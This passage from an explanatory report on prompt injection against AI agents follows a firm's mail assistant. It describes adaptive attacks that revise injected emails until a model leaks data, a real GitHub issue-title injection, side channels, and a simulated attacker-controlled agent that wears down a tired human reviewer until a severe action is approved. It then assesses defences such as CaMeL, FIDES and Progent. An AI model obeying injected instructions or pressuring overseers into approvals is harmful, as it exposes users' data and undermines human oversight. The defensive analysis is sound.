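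Gemini 4 Argon did far better than the rest, which is further evidence that developers can make models more resistant. Its failure rate still rose from 13% of scenarios after 150 attempts to 34% after 320. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the rate would have reached only about 26%, so the attacker seems to have improved with practice. In the competition, by contrast, the same calculation overestimated the number of scenarios in which attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed.

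The attack success rate depended heavily on the attacker's ability. Weaker Gemini models broke none of Gemini 4 Argon's scenarios within 150 attempts. In a second set of runs, three open models broke between 0% and 3.3% of them. Chen and colleagues found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refused to help construct injection attacks, while recent Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models were willing to help. An outsider might therefore struggle to get help from a model as good at constructing attacks as Gemini 4 Argon, at least until open models catch up. Keeping the defending model's reasoning private also helped. When one of the weaker attackers could read that reasoning, Gemini 4 Argon's failure rate rose from zero to 8%.

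The rates in the table don't apply directly to Google's products. To measure the model alone, the researchers switched off the safety classifiers and other protections that normally surround Gemini. In a small comparison with those protections on, an attacker using GLM-5.3 broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. With them off, the same attacker broke the same model in about 89% of the new scenarios. But AgentDojo's attackers have harmful goals, and the attacker had only 25 attempts there instead of 150, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the protections.

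The researchers also did not repeat the 100 scenarios with harmful goals. Some of the failures might have become refusals if the attacker had wanted something obviously dangerous. The harmless version is more relevant to Marlow, though, because sending a price list is ordinary office work.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Recorded attacks by real criminals are much rarer and simpler than these experiments. Chen and colleagues cite one from February 2026, in which an attacker opened a public report on the code-sharing site GitHub with instructions in its title. A coding agent read the title and ran the attacker's code. The incident involved an unauthorised release of the command-line tool made by Cline, a coding assistant company, which later published an account of it.

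Other real uses are closer to cheating than to crime. Kurakin and colleagues mention researchers who hid instructions in their papers to get favourable reviews from AI reviewers. Microsoft found that companies had hidden requests behind "Summarize with AI" buttons to get recommendations.

These attackers left a text where an AI system would read it. The laboratory attackers revised theirs, sometimes hundreds of times, and saw the result of every attempt. A stranger who emails Marlow usually gets no such feedback, and repeated odd messages might make Ruth suspicious. But the stranger could subscribe to the same assistant, practise on his own account and send Marlow only the version that worked. The competition's transfer results suggest that he might succeed even if he practised on a different model.

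Cost is unlikely to stop the attacker, since Chen and colleagues estimate that running their version of the adaptive attack on all 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with 800 attempts at each, costs less than $200. Criminals may not need such methods yet, because many agents still follow an instruction in a single well-placed sentence and older kinds of fraud still work. If so, criminals could turn to adaptive attacks as models become better trained, and the low number of recorded cases would be a poor guide to the attacks Marlow's assistant will face later.

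## What can be enforced outside the model, and at what cost?

Even Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model in Kurakin and colleagues' tests, made the attacker's tool call in 34 of 100 scenarios. But a tool call is only text until the application runs it, so a developer can check it first. The check can enforce the rule that text from outside may inform an action but not authorise it. Under this rule, Marlow's assistant can answer a question in the supplier's email, but an instruction in that email can't authorise it to send the price list outside the firm.

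Ordinary software has to make this check, because a second model could fall for the same email. A rule that software enforces without relying on a model's judgement is called a deterministic control. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares such controls to the reference monitor, a 1972 idea for a small program that checks every attempt to use a protected resource. The program should be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and simple enough to verify.

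### Checks on the call itself

The simplest controls depend only on what the assistant is about to do. Marlow's developer can give it a credential that only allows it to read one folder, and limit attachments to a fixed list of addresses. He can replace free text with typed arguments, so that a recipient must be an entry in the firm's address book. If the assistant has to run commands, he can confine them to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the firm's files or network. He can also make actions reversible, for example by holding outgoing mail for ten minutes.

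How many forbidden calls the code blocks depends heavily on how well it is written. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, wrote four monitors of increasing strictness and tried 33 forbidden calls on each. Some of the calls hid an extra recipient in a list, used an address that resembled a permitted one, or gave a file path that led out of the permitted folder. A list of allowed tools let through 27 of the 33. Simple checks on the arguments let through 18, and more careful checks let through 6. The strictest monitor, which granted only the permissions the user's request needed and restricted where confidential data could go, let through one.

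The researchers then ran two small open models as agents on 13 tasks and planted instructions in what the agents read. The table gives the attack success rate, measured as the share of 156 trials in which the agent achieved the attacker's goal.

| Protection | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| List of allowed tools | 42% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 10% | 21% |
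| Careful argument checks | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions tied to the task | 1% | 8% |
| Marked outside text plus a detector (no monitor) | 10% | 0% |

With the strictest monitor in place, the larger model still attempted the attacker's action in 84% of trials, so the monitor was preventing the harm. The attacks that got through all came from one task, in which the agent had to write a report on pressure readings and the planted text made it write a false one. The agent had permission to write the report, and the monitor had no way to check whether the report was true.

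The detector did better than the monitor on the larger model. But the attack texts were fixed, and adaptive attacks have defeated many detectors that did well against fixed ones. Using the detector and monitor together stopped every attack. This didn't reduce the share of legitimate tasks the larger model completed, but the smaller model completed only 44%, compared with 71% with the monitor alone. Both models are far weaker than those in commercial products.

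Checks on the call itself can't always protect Marlow's price list, because the supplier is in the address book, the price list is a real file, and Ruth might want to send it to him one day. To tell whether Ruth wants the file sent, the software has to track where the decision to send it came from.

### CaMeL makes the plan before reading the email

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) designed a system called CaMeL for this purpose in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It uses two models. The planner receives the user's request but never sees the contents of emails, files or web pages. It writes a short program. For Ruth's request to answer the supplier, the program might look like this:

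`email = search_inbox(from = "timber supplier")`
`question = ask_reader("What does he ask about delivery?", email)`
`schedule = search_files("delivery schedule")`
`reply = ask_reader("Answer from the schedule", question, schedule)`
`send_mail(to = address_book("timber supplier"), body = reply)`

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When a line requires understanding the email, the interpreter passes the email to the second model, the quarantined reader. The reader has no tools and can only return a value, which the interpreter stores under a name such as `question`. If the email demands the price list, the reader may obey and write nonsense into the reply. But it can't add a line to the program, and no existing line opens the price list.

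Fixing the program's steps in advance isn't enough, though. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes attacks on an agent's control flow, which give it a different task, from attacks on its data flow, which corrupt the data it uses to do the right task. Suppose Ruth had asked the assistant to send the quote to the address in a builder's email. The program would take the recipient from that email, and anyone who could alter the text could choose where the quote went.

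CaMeL therefore attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a written policy, such as a rule that a quote may go only to people allowed to read it. If the call breaks the policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

*The Framing Gap* (2026) shows why it helps to separate what each model can access, not just mark which text is untrusted. It tested a small Llama model trained to follow instructions only from a trusted input, with a fetched web page placed in a separate, untrusted input. The model ignored a standard injection but leaked a secret in 32.5% of tests when the attacker reworded the instruction as part of the task. In CaMeL, the model that reads the page never has the secret.

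### What "provable" covers

CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with what its designers call provable security. The same kind of agent without protection solved 84%, or about seven more tasks. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

The guarantee covers what the interpreter will execute. If the labels and the policy are correct, no wording in an email can produce a call that the policy forbids, however many times an attacker tries. A low attack success rate is not this kind of guarantee, because it may rise when the attacker improves.

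But the guarantee holds only if the user, the planner and the tools can be trusted. A poisoned tool description would reach the planner as trusted text. The planner can also misinterpret Ruth's request without any attacker.

CaMeL also does not prevent every leak. Suppose a program fetches a web page only if a private file mentions job cuts. The page's owner never sees the file, but can infer something about it from whether the request arrives. This is an implicit flow, or side channel. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two working side channels against its own system, one of which uses an error that the attacker can trigger. Blocking all such flows would mean forbidding the agent from taking most publicly visible actions after it had read anything private.

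### How FIDES combines labels

CaMeL can't change its plan after reading an email. Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), allows this. Like CaMeL, it hides untrusted text in named variables, but its planner can open one if it needs to. The drawback is that everything the planner decides afterwards counts as untrusted.

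Each piece of data in FIDES has two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label can be the set of people allowed to read the data. If the agent derives z from x and y, the rule for combining them is:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted

If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. The summary's label is at least as restrictive as either document's. This can be stricter than necessary, because the model may have ignored one of the documents, but software can't tell which words influenced the summary.

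FIDES then applies two basic policies. The first allows an action with consequences only if the decision to take it and any arguments that matter are trusted. The second allows data to go only to people in the data's set of readers. A developer can require either or both for each tool.

The design can also let a small amount of untrusted information through. Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to add a meeting to the calendar if the supplier has requested one. The planner can get a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model and open only that. The answer is too short to carry an instruction, so the policy can allow the planner to act on it. The supplier can still control the answer, but Ruth wanted the assistant to act on the supplier's request for a meeting.

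### The mail assistant with labels

Here are the labels that Marlow's developer might assign. He requires both policies for outgoing mail.

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's request | Trusted | Staff |
| Supplier's email | Untrusted | Staff, supplier |
| Accountant's email | Untrusted | Staff, accountant |
| Delivery schedule | Trusted | Staff, supplier |
| Price list | Trusted | Staff, accountant |

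For an ordinary reply about delivery dates, the planner does not read the supplier's email and instead uses the quarantined model to write the answer. The decision to reply is trusted because it came from Ruth. The reply contains untrusted text, but the policy allows that in the body of a message. The supplier is allowed to read both the email and the schedule, so the application sends the reply.

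In the hijacked version, the planner opens the email to check what else the supplier wants and finds the planted request for the price list. Its context now mixes trusted and untrusted text, so the whole context becomes untrusted. If the model then outputs a call to send the price list to the supplier, the call fails the first policy because an untrusted decision led to it, and the second because the supplier isn't allowed to read the list. The application blocks the call without having to recognise an attack.

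Now suppose Ruth tells the assistant to do whatever the accountant asks for in her latest email. The accountant wants the price list, which she is allowed to read. The planner has to open the email to find the request, so its context becomes untrusted, and the application blocks the call to send the list. Ruth has to send the file herself or approve the action, even though there was no attack.

The developer could loosen the rule by letting the assistant send data if either policy is satisfied, as in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). The assistant would then be able to send the list to the accountant, but still not to the supplier. However, a stranger's email could also make it send a false notice to the whole staff, because everyone on staff is allowed to read that email.

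Ruth could instead endorse the accountant's email, which changes its label to trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten jobs for the agent, where one endorsement could replace ten separate approvals. But if the email also contained an instruction hidden in white text, Ruth's endorsement would cover that too.

### Progent, design patterns and the Rule of Two

Other designs are easier to add to an existing product. Shi and colleagues' Progent (2025) checks each tool call against rules about which tools and arguments the agent may use. It can run between an agent and its tools, so the agent doesn't need to change. A model writes the rules from the user's request and can revise them as the task proceeds. Progent doesn't track where the arguments came from, so it can't distinguish an address that Ruth typed from the same address in an email.

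Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) describe six design patterns for resisting prompt injection. In the strictest, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results. Others fix the plan in advance or, like CaMeL, give no tool access to the model that reads outside text. A developer can use these patterns without building a complete system of labels.

Meta's "Rule of Two", also from 2025, is simpler still. Within one session, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The rule resembles the lethal trifecta but also covers changes such as deletions. Its protection depends on what the firm considers sensitive. If Marlow didn't consider its old quotes sensitive, an agent could follow the rule and still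 delete them on a stranger's instructions.

### How these controls do under attack

Costa and colleagues found that an ordinary agent running GPT-4o carried out 152 of the attackers' goals on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, while FIDES carried out none with its policy checks on. When they switched the checks off but kept the hidden variables, 21 attacks succeeded because nothing stopped the planner from opening untrusted text and acting on it.

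Progent's designers reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. When Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small open model, the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then targeted Progent's weakest part, the model that revises the rules, with an attack that presented the harmful action as already approved. The success rate fell further, to 2.6%, but this may simply be because the disguise made the agent less likely to obey. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds tools of this kind, and they acknowledge that their result doesn't rule out a stronger attack.

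Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *AutoDojo*. They used a model to revise injected texts according to whether they worked. Five defences had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the revised attacks got past all of them except Progent. The success rate against PIGuard, one of the guard models discussed earlier, rose from zero to 28.0%. However, the attacking model had no information about which defence it faced, so it could use failed attempts to revise its attacks but couldn't examine Progent's rules for gaps. Narisetty and colleagues point out that nobody has yet tested the whole class of deterministic defences with the kind of adaptive attacks that broke so many trained models and detectors.

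### Where the rules come from

A monitor can enforce a bad policy perfectly. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) observes that the guarantees of CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems all depend on a policy that someone has already specified, and asks where that policy comes from.

*Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) separates the two problems. Its system, CoDA, works with diffusion language models, which draft a whole passage and refine it repeatedly. At each step, CoDA restricts tool names and arguments to the values a policy permits. If Ruth asked to give the accountant view-only access to a report, the model couldn't produce a call that shared it publicly. With an ideal policy for each task, no attacks succeeded. When a model chose the policies from the user's request, the researchers had to trade some security against usefulness.

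Someone also has to assign the labels. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed specified this step fully enough. They note that the deployed version of FIDES trusts any data a developer forgets to label. These systems also generally trust whatever arrives as the user's request, including the prefilled messages behind "Summarize with AI" buttons.

Products already use simpler rules of this type. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code can run read-only tools without the user's approval, but needs it for others. ChatGPT has another deterministic control, which restricts the links it will open. Such rules need much less labelling, but they use less information about why the agent is acting.

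### Harm that stays within the rules

None of these systems can verify that a permitted message is true. A client's false delivery date could pass through the quarantined model into a reply that every policy allows. Costa and colleagues mention an email that makes the model write an empty summary. A policy could also require a message's contents to be trusted, but the assistant could then no longer summarise outside mail.

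Permissions also don't reveal a user's purpose. The employee in the earlier fraud example could still send customers his own bank details, because the system trusts his request and the customers are allowed to read the message.

Asking a person about doubtful cases helps, but approval fatigue limits how often that can work. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated an agent that was fully controlled by an attacker and had no monitor to block it. The agent kept asking for permission from a reviewer who grew tired, and it eventually got a severe action approved in every trial. When software allowed only one request per task, the rate fell to 17.3%. The simulation assumed how the reviewer would behave, so the exact figures mean little, but a limit on repeated requests would be easy to add.

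### The dispute over usefulness

Costa and colleagues measured how many legitimate tasks GPT-4o completed when it was not under attack. The table compares an ordinary agent, the same agent with policy checks, and FIDES with policy checks.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
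| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered much of the performance lost to the checks, except in travel. Most travel tools were harmless enough to use after reading untrusted text, and the main problem there was the model's trouble with variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES's travel score rose to 68%. Many of the banking failures were by design, because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in a file that an attacker could have written.

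A better model can't remove that second kind of loss. In *AgentDyn* (2026), Li, Wen and colleagues built 60 longer tasks in which the agent has to change its plan and follow some helpful instructions from outside, such as a request to log in before paying. CaMeL lost much of its usefulness because it depends on its first plan. Progent also did badly because it is hard to write accurate rules for a large set of tools. Li and colleagues conclude that nearly all existing defences are far from ready for real use.

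They also argue that AgentDojo overstates how well these systems work, because only 6 of its 97 tasks need a new plan partway through. Costa and colleagues use a broader test, counting any task where the right actions depend on outside data the agent reads. Over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks meet that test. The two groups therefore disagree about how common the hard cases are, even within one benchmark.

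Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, reply that counting failed tasks is unfair. A firm that doesn't trust its agent will ask a person to approve every consequential action, and labels can show which of those requests are unnecessary. They compared four agents running o3-mini on AgentDojo. The third column gives the total number of approvals needed for the tasks each agent completed.

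| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

Prudentia is a new version of FIDES in which the planner has access to the policies and plans to avoid breaking them. In a separate test on imitation websites, it stopped every attack without asking for approval, while ordinary agents deviated from their tasks in 15% to 61% of cases. The tasks only involved posting a comment or voting for a post, so the agent never had to read untrusted text to decide what to do.

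This argument is good for a firm that would otherwise check every action, but weaker for one that would let the agent run freely, because that firm would be adding approvals rather than removing them. The comparison also depends on people approving legitimate actions and stopping harmful ones, which they often fail to do.

Label tracking reduces an agent's usefulness most on requests that let someone else's text decide what the agent does. The AutoDojo tests divided requests into those that specify everything, those that name the action but take details from a document, and those that ask the agent to do whatever the document requires. Attacks succeeded much more often on the third kind. Label tracking therefore tends to block agents on the requests where unprotected agents are most vulnerable, and some of the work it prevents was never safe to delegate in that form.

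Marlow could avoid much of this drawback by making its requests more specific. For example, Ruth can ask the assistant to send the accountant the price list instead of asking it to do what the accountant wants. This is harder with a coding agent, which has to act on error messages to repair a program. Fu and colleagues suggest tying each message to what its sender is authorised to control, so that a backend service could report its own failure but couldn't cause the agent to change the developer's password files. They haven't built or tested such a system.
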